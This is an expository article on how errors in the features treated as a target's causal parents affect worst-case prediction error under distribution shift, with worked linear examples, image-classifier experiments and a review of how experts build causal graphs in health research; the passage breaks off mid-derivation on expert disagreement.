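# When the features treated as causes are wrong: errors in causal parent sets and their effect on robust prediction

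## Causal parents and the promise of stable prediction

A statistical predictor estimates a target, such as whether a patient has a lung disease, from the patient's other recorded features. Analysts usually fit it on data from one place and period and then apply it in others, where it may be less accurate. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, give typical reasons from medicine: hospitals' record systems use different coding definitions, a model built on hospital patients is used in the community, or a successful model improves treatment and so changes the outcomes it predicts. One proposed remedy is to let the predictor use only the direct causes of its target. In theory, this protects it against large changes in its inputs, provided the list of causes is right.

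### Graphs, parents and environments

Suppose a clinic records two features, smoking and cough. Smoking contributes to a disease, and the disease makes people cough. A causal graph, also called a directed acyclic graph (DAG), is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no loops. Here the graph is smoking → disease → cough. *Causality matters in medical imaging* recommends such diagrams because they make an analyst's assumptions explicit, so that others can dispute them.

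The causal parents of the target are its direct causes among the variables in the graph, each shown by an arrow straight into the target. Which variables are parents therefore depends on what the graph includes. If the clinic also measured the tissue damage through which smoking acts, damage would be the parent and smoking an indirect cause. Cough is an anticausal feature, meaning an effect of the target. The parent set is the list of features that an analyst or algorithm treats as the causal parents, rightly or wrongly. A causal predictor is a model trained only on the parent set, while an all-feature predictor uses every available feature, including cough.

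An environment, or domain, is a setting with its own distribution of the data, such as a hospital, a state or a year. An intervention is a change imposed on a variable from outside that leaves the other mechanisms as they were. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) formalizes an intervention as replacing the equation that determines a variable with a constant and keeping the rest of the model. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) also allows soft interventions, which change how a variable is generated without fixing its value. Differences between environments can then be treated as the results of interventions. For example, a tobacco tax intervenes on smoking, and a winter virus intervenes on cough.

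The following figures are invented. In every environment, 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have the disease, and 80% of people with the disease cough. Normally, 20% of healthy people cough too.

| Environment | Ill, among smokers | Ill, among people who cough | Ill, among smokers who cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, where half the adults smoke | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Town B, where a tax has cut smoking to one adult in ten | 20% | 14% | 50% |
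| Town A in winter, when a virus makes half of all healthy people cough | 20% | 17% | 29% |

The smoking column stays constant. This is called invariance, which means that the distribution of the target given a set of features is the same in every environment. The cough column shows concept shift, where this distribution changes between environments. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* treats concept shift as one of three basic types of shift, along with covariate shift, where the distribution of the features changes, and prior probability shift, where the target becomes more or less common.

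The cough column differs between the two towns, even though the tax did not change how the disease produces a cough, because by Bayes' rule the chance of disease given a cough depends on how common the disease is. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, point out that much of machine learning likewise predicts a cause from its effect. In handwriting recognition, for instance, the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the classifier has to infer the intention from the image.

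The last column shows that smoking and cough together predict as well in Town B as in Town A, and fail only when something interferes with cough itself. Anticausal features such as cough therefore remain useful as long as the mechanisms that produce them do not change.

### The structural equation for the target

Let Y be a score for the severity of the disease and let P stand for its causal parents. A structural equation states how Y comes about:

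Y = f(P) + ε

Here f is a fixed function and ε is noise, which collects every other influence on Y. The noise has mean zero and is independent of P. When P has a known value p, Y equals f(p) plus noise, so its distribution depends only on f and the distribution of ε. A tax on tobacco changes how often each value p occurs. A virus changes the equation for cough, in which Y is an input. Neither changes f or ε, so the distribution of Y given P stays the same. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Economists and statisticians also call it autonomy or modularity.

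Stable prediction from causal parents depends on the assumption that a mechanism stays fixed while its inputs vary. Schölkopf and colleagues find this plausible for a mechanism of nature "that does not care what we feed into it". Their example is the splicing of genetic material, whose basic machinery may be stable across species even though the genomes differ. The assumption is less obviously plausible when the target is a diagnosis that a doctor enters in a record, because the rule for entering it can vary between hospitals.

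Whether an invariant rule has a constant error depends on the target. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) note in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that, with the additive equation above, the expected squared error of the causal predictor is the variance of ε in every environment. For other targets, the error can change with the mix of cases. In the invented towns, a predictor that gives each person the correct probability from smoking alone has a mean squared error of about 0.09 in Town A and 0.03 in Town B, only because smokers' outcomes are harder to predict and Town B has fewer smokers.

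### The minimax result and its conditions

The risk R(g, e) of a predictor g in environment e is its expected squared error E[(Y − g(X))²] in that environment, where X contains all the features. The worst-case risk of g is the largest value of R(g, e) over a stated class of shifts. A predictor is minimax optimal if no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk.

In a small linear model, let smoking be X, let severity be Y = X + ε, and let cough be Z = Y + η, where ε and η are independent normal noise with variance 1. In familiar conditions, the best all-feature predictor is (X + Z)/2, with an expected squared error of 0.5, while the causal predictor, X alone, has an error of 1. Now let a virus add a constant c to everyone's cough. The all-feature error becomes 0.5 + c²/4, and the causal error is still 1. The causal predictor is better once c exceeds about 1.4, and the all-feature error grows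 without limit as c increases.

The causal predictor, which returns the mean of Y given its causal parents, has the lowest worst-case risk over arbitrary interventions on the features. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) describes this result as well known. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a version for any invariant set of features, with the worst case taken over all distributions in which the target keeps the same relation to that set. Intuitively, arbitrary interventions can always turn the remaining features into pure noise, and in that environment no predictor has lower risk than the causal one.

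The result needs several things to hold at once.

1. The clinic observes every causal parent, and the parent set consists of exactly these. Peters and colleagues give an example in which dropping one direct cause, or replacing it with an indirect one, can destroy invariance.
2. No environment changes the target's own mechanism, neither f nor the distribution of ε. Otherwise there is concept shift even given the true parents.
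3. There is no hidden confounder, an unmeasured common cause of a feature and the target. With one present, ε is no longer independent of the features. Christiansen and colleagues note that an intervention on the features then preserves the distribution of the target given the features and the confounder together, but may change it given the features alone.
4. The recorded features are the variables that do the causing, and the clinic measures them without error.
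5. The class of shifts is wide enough. For linear models and interventions of limited strength, other predictors can have a lower worst-case risk, as in the cough example when c cannot exceed 1.4.
6. The analyst has learned f accurately wherever the new data fall. If interventions push the features outside the range seen in training, Christiansen and colleagues show that this takes strong assumptions about the shape of f.

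An analyst can test whether a relation was the same across the environments already observed, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot show whether it will hold in the next one. They doubt that anyone can prove something useful about prediction in an unseen environment without an assumption like the one about the target's mechanism.

Kühne and colleagues look more closely at how broad the class of shifts is. They define the stable blanket as the parents, the direct effects of the target that no intervention can reach, directly or through another intervened effect, and the other causes of those effects. A blood marker that every hospital measures in the same way might be such an effect. The stable blanket is also invariant, and its predictor does at least as well in every environment as the one based on parents alone. If interventions can reach every direct effect,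 the stable blanket contains only the parents, and the two predictors are the same. In simulations with a linear model, the error of both predictors stayed constant as the permitted interventions grew stronger. The predictor that used all features did well under weak interventions, but its error rose steeply under stronger ones because it relied on a feature that could be manipulated.

A worst-case guarantee does not cover average error, so an analyst who expects mild shifts may reasonably prefer the predictor that uses all features. But Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found a model in which using only the causal parents can also give lower error on average. In this model, the target affects one additional feature, with a strength drawn anew for each environment. If these strengths average zero, a predictor fitted to the pooled data with every feature never has a lower expected error on new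 environments than one that uses only the parents. If the average is not zero, the parents are guaranteed to predict better only when the strengths vary enough.

In *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that, in diagnosis, predicted probabilities are likely to carry over less well to new populations when the predictor is an effect of the disease. Their two deliberately simple examples support this mechanism but don't show how often it determines whether predictions carry over in practice.

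### Four ways for a parent set to go wrong

The parent set can come from human judgement, as when a doctor or epidemiologist draws the graph from what is known about the disease, or from causal discovery, in which an algorithm infers all or part of a causal graph from data. Many of these algorithms look for statistical independences and assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the graph. Faithfulness would fail if, for example, a drug helped by one route exactly as much as it harmed by another, so that the two effects cancelled. Even when faithfulness holds, the data are typically compatible with more than one graph, as Schölkopf and colleagues observe. Researchers can also combine the two sources, for instance by having an expert rule out some arrows and an algorithm decide among the rest.

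Whatever the source, the errors fall into four kinds, and they differ in how much they add to the worst-case risk.

A wrong arrow misstates a direct relation between variables that the clinic has measured. People with damaged lungs exercise less, and an analyst who sees the association may draw an arrow from exercise to the disease when the effect runs mainly the other way. This puts a non-parent into the parent set, which is an inclusion error. The opposite mistake, reading a true cause as an effect, leaves a true parent out, which is an omission error.

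A missing parent is a direct cause left out of the parent set because nobody recorded it or because nobody thought it relevant. If asbestos exposure contributes to the disease and the clinic ignores it, its influence becomes part of the noise term. A town with an old shipyard then has a different noise distribution, and smokers there fall ill more often than predicted.

Every arrow among the measured variables may be correct even when there is a hidden confounder. Suppose that poverty, which no one records, leads people to smoke and also exposes them to bad air at home. Smoking then predicts the disease partly because smokers are more likely to be poor and to breathe bad air. A law that reduces smoking among rich and poor alike would break the link between poverty and smoking, so the old relation between smoking and disease would no longer hold. An unrecorded parent of the target that also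 affects a listed feature is both a hidden confounder and a missing parent.

A noisy proxy is a recorded variable that stands in imperfectly for the actual cause. The clinic has only patients' reports of how much smoke they inhaled, and patients in one town may report more honestly than patients in another. Pearl's example is a study in two cities that records language proficiency instead of age. The cities can have the same age distribution but differ in how proficiency depends on age, so a difference in the proxy need not reflect a difference in the cause.

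These errors can arise even in a small physical system that people built. Kühne and colleagues worked with a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which a coloured light source illuminates infrared and visible-light sensors. Its makers had published part of its causal structure and warned that a missing arrow did not exclude an effect or a hidden confounder. Kühne and colleagues tested the graph that a reader would draw by ignoring this warning. According to that graph, readings of the same type at different positions should be independent once the colour settings are known. In most of the training environments, the tests rejected some of these independences at the 1% level. They suggest that the likely cause is a hidden confounder such as background lighting. The colour settings were the stable blanket under the mistaken graph, but a predictor restricted to them had a higher error in the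 reference environment than predictors that also used two further sensor readings.

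## Which mistakes in a parent set raise the worst-case error

The mistaken graph of the light tunnel made predictions less accurate, but the effect of a wrong parent set varies widely with which feature the analyst got wrong and which variable later shifts. Small linear models make it possible to calculate this effect exactly. In the models below, X₁ is smoking, X₂ is exposure to asbestos, Y is the severity of the lung disease and C is cough. All four have mean zero in training. X₁, X₂ and every noise term have variance 1, and the noise terms are independent. Each predictor is the best linear fit to unlimited training data, so any difference in risk comes from the choice of features.

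If the parent set is exact and there is no hidden confounder, the risk stays at 1 however the features shift. *Causal Regularization* (2022) describes such a constant risk as the best possible guarantee, provided the analyst can estimate the causal model from the training data. An analyst who uses a wrong parent set estimates a model other than the causal one.

### An effect in the parent set

Let Y = X₁ + e and C = Y + n, as in the earlier example. There, adding cough to smoking halved the risk, and the addition did damage only when a virus shifted everyone's cough by more than about 1.4. An analyst who mistakes cough for a cause ends up with the same predictor. After a shift of d in cough, its prediction error is

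Y − (X₁ + C)/2 = (e − n − d)/2

X₁ has dropped out, so a tobacco tax leaves the risk at 0.5 no matter how far it cuts smoking.

Cough can also change in ways other than a shift in its mean. If coughs become more variable, so that n has variance v, the risk is (1 + v)/4, and the mistake is harmful only when v exceeds 3. If the clinic instead stops asking about cough and records the training average, zero, for every patient, the risk rises to 1.25, even though none of the recorded values is extreme. This happens because the predictor's smoking term captures only half the effect of smoking, and the cough term no longer supplies the other half.

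When the parent set includes several effects of Y, the increase in error depends on whether they shift together. Suppose there are nine, each equal to Y plus its own noise. The best fit gives each a weight of 0.1, and the risk falls to 0.1. If only one shifts by d, for example because a hospital changes a single test, the risk rises by d²/100, and the causal predictor does better only once |d| passes about 9.5. If all nine shift by d in the same direction, the risk rises by 0.81d², and the causal predictor does better once |d| passes about 1.05.

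### A cause missing from the parent set

Now let Y = X₁ + X₂ + e, and suppose smoking and asbestos exposure have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because shipyard workers smoke more than other people. The analyst leaves asbestos out. Patients who smoke one unit more have, on average, half a unit more asbestos exposure, so the fitted slope on smoking is 1.5 instead of 1. The training risk is 1.75, of which 1 comes from e and 0.75 from the part of X₂ that smoking does not predict.

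Suppose a rule then sets everyone's smoking to the value a and leaves exposure to asbestos as it was. The prediction is 1.5a, the target is a + X₂ + e, and the risk is 2 + 0.25a², which is 6 at a = 4. Even at a = 0 the risk is higher than in training, because smoking no longer helps predict exposure to asbestos.

Christiansen and colleagues divide the risk in a way that shows where the loss arises. Write f(X) for the true effect of the recorded features, g(X) for the prediction, and ξ for everything else that affects the target, which here is X₂ + e. Then

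risk = E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))]

In training, the three terms are 0.25, 2 and −0.5, which add up to 1.75. The negative term is the gain from using smoking as a sign of asbestos exposure. An intervention that makes smoking independent of asbestos removes this gain and changes the first term to 0.25a². A slope of 1 would make the first and last terms zero and give a risk of 2 for every a.

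Christiansen and colleagues prove that f has the lowest worst-case risk if the shifts include at least one intervention that breaks the link between the recorded features and the hidden variables. Ordinary regression doesn't find f when there is a hidden confounder, such as the worker's occupation here. The wrong slope would also do better in validation on more patients from the same town, with a risk of 1.75 against 2 for f.

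Even the right slope does not protect against a shift in the missing cause. If asbestos exposure shifts by m while smoking stays the same, the risk is 1.75 + m² with a slope of 1.5 and 2 + m² with a slope of 1. No slope removes the m², because the recorded feature does not reflect the shift. The minimax result of Christiansen and colleagues does not apply here, because their interventions act on observed variables and leave the distribution of the hidden ones unchanged.

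The growth rates depend on the coefficients as well as the type of mistake. If asbestos had an effect of 0.1 per unit instead of 1, the same shift would add only 0.01m². Omitting a cause with a weak effect can therefore raise the risk less than including a symptom with a large weight, although both errors make the risk unbounded if shifts have no limit.

### When an effect makes up for a missing cause

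The two errors can also occur together. Suppose asbestos is unmeasured and independent of smoking, and cough is available as C = Y + n. A regression on smoking alone has the correct slope of 1, and its risk is 2 in training and 2 + m² when asbestos shifts by m. Adding cough combines an inclusion error with the omission of asbestos. The best fit is then X₁/3 + 2C/3, and its prediction error is (X₂ + e − 2n)/3. The risk is 2/3 in training and 2/3 + m²/9 after the shift.

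The predictor with two mistakes is better for every value of m. More asbestos makes the disease worse, which makes people cough more, so the prediction moves by two thirds of the change in the target. An effect of the target can therefore compensate for an incomplete list of causes, and more effects compensate better. With k effects, each with its own noise, the risk is 2/(2k + 1) + m²/(2k + 1)², so with ten effects the shift adds only m²/441.

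*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025), which concerns data that are themselves graphs, argues that when a selection omits some causal parts and includes some spurious ones, both its inputs and the target's relation to them shift more between environments. The paper concludes that every selection other than the full set of causal parts has a greater discrepancy between environments than the full set.

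The full parent set in the lung model is consistent with this, since its risk never changes. But an analyst without a record of asbestos cannot use that set. For this analyst, adding cough makes the inputs less stable, because cough shifts by m, but it also makes the predictions more accurate, because it reduces the unexplained shift in the target from m to m/3.

The repair depends on a stable mechanism for cough. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a single shift might affect both the causes and the effects of a disease. If asbestos shifts by m and cough shifts by a further d, the risk is 2/3 + (m − 2d)²/9. Closing a shipyard, for example, might lower both exposure to asbestos and the dust that makes healthy people cough. The two shifts then partly offset each other, and they cancel at m = 2d. If cough instead shifts by the same amount as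 asbestos but in the opposite direction (d = −m), the risk is 2/3 + m², which grows as fast as it does without cough.

### Mistakes that do no harm

Some wrong entries in a parent set do not raise the worst-case error in large samples. For example, an analyst might list yellow finger stains from smoking as a cause of lung disease because the two are correlated, although neither causes the other. If the list also contains every true parent and there is no hidden confounder, the noise e is independent of the stains, and the best fit gives them a coefficient of zero. A new soap that removes the stains then does not affect the predictions. The same holds for any feature that is not a descendant of the target, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from the target to it.

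Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, describe the stable blanket by what the analyst has to leave out. In causal graphs without hidden confounding, this is only the target's direct effects whose mechanisms shift and everything downstream of those effects. Prediction therefore doesn't require separating causes from harmless non-causes, as long as the analyst can recognise the effects that shift and has measured all the parents.

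The coefficient is exactly zero only with unlimited data. With 1,000 patients, the estimated coefficient on a stain score (smoking plus unit noise) would typically differ from zero by about 0.03, and a ten-unit shift in the score would then add about 0.1 to the risk on average. The coefficient would also be nonzero if smoking were missing from the list of parents. The stains would then be a noisy proxy for smoking, with a coefficient of 0.5, and the soap would make the predictions worse.

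An omission can be harmless too. Suppose tissue damage caused by smoking replaces asbestos exposure as X₂ in the model with correlated causes. The slope of 1.5 is then the total effect of smoking, of which 1 is direct and 0.5 comes through the damage. When a rule sets smoking to a, the damage changes too, and the risk is 1.75 for every value of a. The risk rises only if something else changes the damage, such as a drug that repairs tissue.

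Peters and colleagues search for causes by comparing environments. They say that when hidden variables violate their method's assumptions, the selected features may not all be direct causes of the target, but in most cases they are still direct or indirect causes. Such a set excludes the target's effects, but predictions based on it can still get worse when the path from an indirect cause to the target changes.

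Missing variables further up the graph matter less. Bühlmann notes that the invariance result allows hidden variables that act on the features, as long as they do not confound the features with the target. For example, tobacco advertising can be left out of the data if it affects the disease only through smoking.

### Why the minimax result stops ranking the predictors

The table gives the risks for one model that contains both kinds of error. Here Y = X₁ + X₂ + e and C = Y + n, and smoking is independent of asbestos.

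| Features used | Risk in training | After asbestos shifts by m | After cough shifts by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and asbestos (the true parents) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking, asbestos and cough | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + d²/4 |
| Smoking | 2 | 2 + m² | 2 |
| Smoking and cough | 0.67 | 0.67 + m²/9 | 0.67 + 4d²/9 |

If m and d have no limit, the worst-case risk is 1 for the true parents and infinite for every other set. The minimax result therefore favors the true parents, but it gives no reason to prefer an incomplete set of causes to a predictor that uses every feature.

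Kostin and colleagues study linear systems without hidden confounding, where a shift of strength t is added to some of the features. If the target is independent of the shift given the chosen features, the risk stays the same. For any other choice of features, the risk grows in proportion to t², unless the coefficients happen to cancel exactly. Leaving out one true cause can therefore make the risk grow in proportion to t², just as including many effects of the target can.

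Their main example has two causes and two effects, and the shift moves both causes and one of the effects by t. Predicting from the two causes alone gives a constant risk of 1, and adding the effect that the shift doesn't move lowers it to 0.5. Using all four features gives a risk of 1/3 + t²/9. This is the lowest of the three while t is below about 1.22, and it stays below the risk from the two causes alone until t reaches about 2.45. Predicting from only the first cause gives an unbounded risk.

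An analyst could select that single cause even if the data contain no sign that it is a mistake. Kostin and colleagues suppose that the training data come from two environments that differ only in the first cause. A method that keeps the features common to all invariant sets then selects only this cause. The selection contains no false cause, but it fails when the second cause changes.

Dropping a true cause can even reduce the error by coincidence. In the same example, removing the second cause from the full set of four features gives a risk of 0.4 + 0.04t². This is lower than the risk with all four features once t exceeds about 0.97, because the missing cause and the shifted effect move in ways that largely offset each other. If the effect moved in the opposite direction, the risk would be 0.4 + 0.36t², and dropping the cause would raise the risk at every value of t.

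When shifts are limited in size, the ranking depends on which variable shifts. For example, an analyst without asbestos records must choose between the last two rows of the table. If only asbestos can shift, by at most 3, the worst-case risk is 11 for smoking alone and 1.67 for smoking with cough. If only cough can shift, by at most 3, the worst-case risk is 2 for smoking alone and 4.67 for smoking with cough.

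If asbestos and cough can each shift by up to D in either direction, independently of each other, the worst-case risk is 2 + D² when predicting from smoking alone and 2/3 + D² when predicting from smoking and cough. Smoking alone, the incomplete causal list, is therefore worse by 4/3 for every D. It has the lower worst-case risk only if cough can shift sufficiently further than asbestos.

Methods for bounded shifts give less protection against large shifts in exchange for lower risk under smaller ones. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over a class of interventions never has a higher worst-case risk than the true causal function if the actual interventions fall within that class. If they fall outside it, the predictor can do worse. In the model with only smoking and cough, an analyst who expects |d| to stay below 2 would give cough a weight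 of 1/6 instead of 1/2. The worst-case risk is then 5/6, compared with 1 for the causal predictor, but it rises above 1 if |d| exceeds about 3.2.

### Wrong independence constraints in image classifiers

The linear models show what can happen, and experiments with images give some idea of how much harm a structural mistake does in practice. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied classifiers that must ignore a nuisance attribute, such as the lighting in a photograph. A common approach adds a training penalty that pushes the classifier's output towards independence from the attribute. The correct form of independence depends on the causal graph.

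If a hidden common cause links the attribute to the label, the causal features are unconditionally independent of the attribute. If the label affects the attribute, the two are independent only among images with the same label. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint is valid for all such relations. An algorithm that always applies the same constraint will therefore fail on some datasets.

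This was tested on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. Lighting was correlated with category in the training environments, at 0.9 and 0.95, but not in the test environment. The correct constraint required independence from lighting among images with the same label and environment. With this constraint, the classifier reached 85.4% accuracy in the test environment.

| Independence from lighting imposed | Accuracy in the test environment |
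|---|---|
| Given label and environment (correct) | 85.4% |
| Given label only | 79.7% |
| Given environment only | 76.2% |
| Without any condition | 72.7% |
| None (standard training) | 65.5% |

All three wrong constraints lowered accuracy compared with the correct one, but each was still better than no constraint. This comparison makes the wrong constraints look better than they should, because Kaur and colleagues chose the penalty strength using validation data that followed the test distribution, which an analyst facing an unseen environment doesn't have. When Kaur and colleagues varied the penalty strength, accuracy with the constraint that conditioned only on environment fell below 40% under strong penalties, while accuracy with the correct constraint hardly changed.

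The same mistake can do much more harm in one dataset than in another. Leaving the environment out of the condition lowered performance by 5.7 percentage points on small NORB, but by only 0.7 points on a set of coloured handwritten digits. Kaur and colleagues attribute the difference to how the environments were created. The digits in every environment came from the same distribution, whereas the toys in small NORB differed between environments, so the causal features shifted too. As in the linear models, an error in the assumed structure mattered when the variable it concerned shifted between environments.

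In another test, the lighting and the camera's horizontal angle both changed, but only the lighting was related to the category. When Kaur and colleagues deliberately swapped these roles in the information they gave the algorithm, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%. Standard training reached 64.0%, so the swap removed most of the benefit of the causal information. Accuracy had a standard error of about 1.6 points both with and without the swap, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

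These mistakes concern how a nuisance attribute relates to the label, which is somewhat different from a wrong list of parents, and the experiments cover only a few artificial shifts. The experiments still support the view that causal information helps when it is correct, and that relying on it more heavily makes errors in it more harmful.

### How small error rates add up

A parent set is the result of many separate judgements. Suppose an analyst classifies 15 features as parents or non-parents, and each classification is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all 15 are correct is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The analyst makes 1.5 mistakes on average, and the chance of two or more is about 45%. To have a 90% chance of classifying all 15 correctly, the analyst would need an accuracy of about 99.3% on each feature.

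Some mistakes do not raise the worst-case error, as the yellow fingers example shows. If five of the 15 features are parents, five are effects of the target and five are neither, then wrongly including any that are neither does no harm in large samples, as long as the rest of the list is right. Only the other ten features have to be classified correctly, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

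These figures are probably too low because they assume that mistakes are independent. Someone who misunderstands how a disease develops is likely to misclassify several related features at once, so mistakes cluster in fewer lists and more lists have none. In the extreme case, where the 15 classifications are either all correct or all wrong, 90% of lists would be perfect and 10% would misclassify every feature.

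## How experts draw causal graphs and how far they can be trusted

The 90% accuracy in these calculations was invented. Experts' real accuracy is hard to measure because, for most diseases, nobody has the true graph to compare with theirs. Researchers have instead looked at how experts build their graphs and how much they agree with each other. In one heart trial, the researchers already knew the answer, so they could also check whether the graphs led to it.

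Nearly all of this work comes from health research, where analysts usually draw a graph to estimate the effect of one exposure on an outcome, such as the effect of smoking on lung disease. A confounder here is any common cause of the exposure and the outcome, recorded or not. The analyst uses the graph to derive an adjustment set, the variables to hold constant so that confounders don't distort the estimate. An analyst who wants a causal predictor instead takes the parent set from the same graph.

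### Building a graph step by step

A team first chooses the outcome and lists the variables that might matter. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, advise teams to do this without regard to what the database contains. They also recommend defining variables specifically, such as "years of schooling" instead of "education".

The team then proposes arrows, from the literature or from its own judgement. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* sets out a protocol for using the literature. The reviewer draws each study's conclusion as a small graph, assesses each arrow, combines the arrows from all the studies into one or more larger graphs, and logs the decisions. Relying on earlier studies can carry their mistakes into the new graph. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a scoping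 review, warns that the original researchers may have adjusted for a variable without any causal reasoning. It suggests listing the common causes that similar studies used and then discussing them with experts, though it found little guidance on how to consult experts.

Time order limits which arrows are possible, since a cause has to come before its effect. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, point out that time order can be used even when knowledge about two variables is contested or missing. A cautious team can therefore start from a saturated graph, in which every variable has an arrow to every later one, and remove an arrow only when confident there is no direct effect. A saturated graph with n variables has n(n − 1)/2 arrows, so 12 variables give 66.

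Once the team has settled any disputes, by discussion or a formal rating procedure, it can derive the adjustment set with software such as DAGitty, a free program for drawing and analysing causal graphs. A set of variables meets the usual rule, the backdoor criterion, if it blocks every non-causal path between the exposure and the outcome and contains no effect of the exposure.

Applied studies often report a shorter process. In *Impact of Noradrenaline Administration Dosage*, a study of inflamed veins in intensive-care patients, the researchers listed possible risk factors from earlier papers and their own consensus. They connected these factors to the drug and the outcome with one-way arrows, then used DAGitty to identify the confounders.

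### Where errors enter

Causal graphs have no loops, but smoking can damage the lungs, and the resulting illness can make people stop smoking. If a clinic records smoking only on the day of diagnosis, the record partly reflects the disease. An analyst who draws an arrow from this record to the disease therefore puts a partly anticausal feature into the parent set. Splitting smoking into an earlier and a later variable removes the loop, but this helps only if the data include the earlier one.

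Coarse survey variables cause a similar problem. A question about "breathing problems" covers both childhood asthma, which may contribute to later lung disease, and breathlessness, which the disease causes, so no single arrow between the answer and the disease would be right. Teams also create coarse variables themselves. *Consensus elements for observational research on COVID-19-related long-term outcomes* merged items such as chronic heart disease and chronic kidney disease into a "comorbidities" category, partly to make the graph easier to read.

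Experts leave other variables out of the graph entirely. Ellison and Rhoma list the failure to include unmeasured variables among the main weaknesses in how researchers use these graphs. Experts tend to think first of the variables in their database, so they can overlook those that were never recorded.

Missing arrows are harder to notice than wrong ones. An analyst who leaves out an arrow assumes that the direct effect is exactly zero, whereas drawing the arrow allows for an effect of any size. In *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, Tennant, Murray and colleagues suggest that researchers still leave out plausible arrows because they are reluctant to declare a causal relation without strong evidence, and because a graph with many arrows is hard to read.

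The team's own work gives some support to the second reason. When Tennant and colleagues first extracted data from 144 published graphs, they miscounted the variables or arrows in 56 of them, and 54 of those mistakes involved arrows. They made more errors on larger graphs. If trained reviewers miscount the arrows in a finished graph, the people drawing it can plausibly overlook some too.

Experts sometimes leave out an arrow that their own variable definitions imply. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* published its causal graph before the analysis and assumed that none of the outcome variables affected another. It later judged this assumption likely false because it had classified every study without a control group as neither randomized nor blinded, so whether a study had a control group partly determined the other two variables. Checking the graph against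 the data revealed further missing links.

### What published graphs leave out

Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that mentioned causal graphs in their abstracts or keywords, or cited DAGitty. Only 144 of these (62%) made a graph available. About half stated the adjustment set that followed from the graph, and 21% stated which causal effect they were trying to estimate.

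The median graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows, so its makers had ruled out a direct effect for 37 of the 66 pairs of variables. If one in twenty of those judgements were wrong, the graph would be missing about two arrows. Four of the 144 graphs were saturated, with an arrow between every pair of variables. Unmeasured variables appeared in 37% of the graphs, and 17% had at least one node that combined several variables.

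The articles rarely gave reasons for individual arrows. Eight of the 144 cited a source for at least one arrow. Tennant and colleagues think citations would be more useful for the arrows left out. None of the articles reported trying to check the graph against the data.

Many researchers also departed from their own graphs. In 73% of the 234 articles, they reported results from an adjustment set that differed from the one the graph implied or whose origin was unclear. Some added variables because they were known to be associated with the exposure and outcome, and 18% of the articles used additional statistical criteria to select variables. A reader of such an article can't tell whether the final adjustment set reflects causal knowledge or the fit to one dataset.

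These figures describe how graphs were reported, and a badly reported graph may still be correct. The sample also over-represents DAGitty users and ends in 2017. However, the review shows that readers often had no graph to check, and that the researchers had not reported checking their graphs.

### Workshops and expert panels

Rodrigues and colleagues involved more people in drawing causal graphs. Their online workshop on written consultations between patients and staff in English primary care had 20 participants, including patients, health professionals, researchers, health service commissioners and industry representatives. Participants worked in three mixed groups over two 30-minute sessions, first listing outcomes and influences on the use of online consultation, and then refining the graph for a single outcome.

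The organisers had planned to start the second session from a saturated graph and ask which arrows the participants could remove. Instead, the groups spent the time naming confounders, and the research team filled in missing arrows afterwards. The participants found it hard to draw graphs without previous experience, so the facilitators drew for them. The team later emailed all the graphs to the participants for comment but received few replies.

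The research team had separately drawn its own graph from the literature. For the effect of online consultation on the use of hospital services, the two graphs shared seven confounders, including age, income and health literacy. Six others, such as the patient's gender and the number of patients per provider, were only in the research team's graph, and two, the patient's level of English and digital literacy, were only in the workshop group's. The final graph included all 15.

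Hasani, Musa and colleagues (2024) used a more formal method in *Constructing causal pathways for premature cardiovascular disease mortality using directed acyclic graphs*. They built an initial graph with the ESC-DAGs protocol, then consulted 12 experts by the fuzzy Delphi method. In a Delphi exercise, experts rate a list of statements and the organisers look for consensus. The fuzzy version treats each rating as a range instead of a single number, to allow for vague judgements. The experts reached consensus on 45 causal paths. The revised graph implied, for example, that an estimate of the total effect of diabetes on early cardiovascular death should adjust for age, dietary pattern, family history, sex hormones and physical activity.

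Hasani and colleagues also tested different graphs on survey data linked to death records, and report that the experts' ratings agreed with the accuracy of the regression models. This is weak evidence that the arrows are right, because a regression can also become more accurate when it includes an effect of the target, as in the cough example.

The experts in that study responded to an existing graph, so their agreement is less informative than agreement between people who had worked separately. The COVID-19 exercise had the same limitation. Four groups worked on graphs during a two-day remote meeting, but none finished. A core group of investigators then held four more meetings, drew one graph for the effect of infection on death within 12 months, and circulated it until everyone agreed. That consensus does not show how similar four independent graphs would have been.

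### What disagreement proves

Disagreement between experts puts a lower limit on their errors even when nobody knows the true graph. Suppose two experts each answer yes or no to the same list of possible arrows and give different answers on a fraction d of them. On each disputed arrow, exactly one of them is wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

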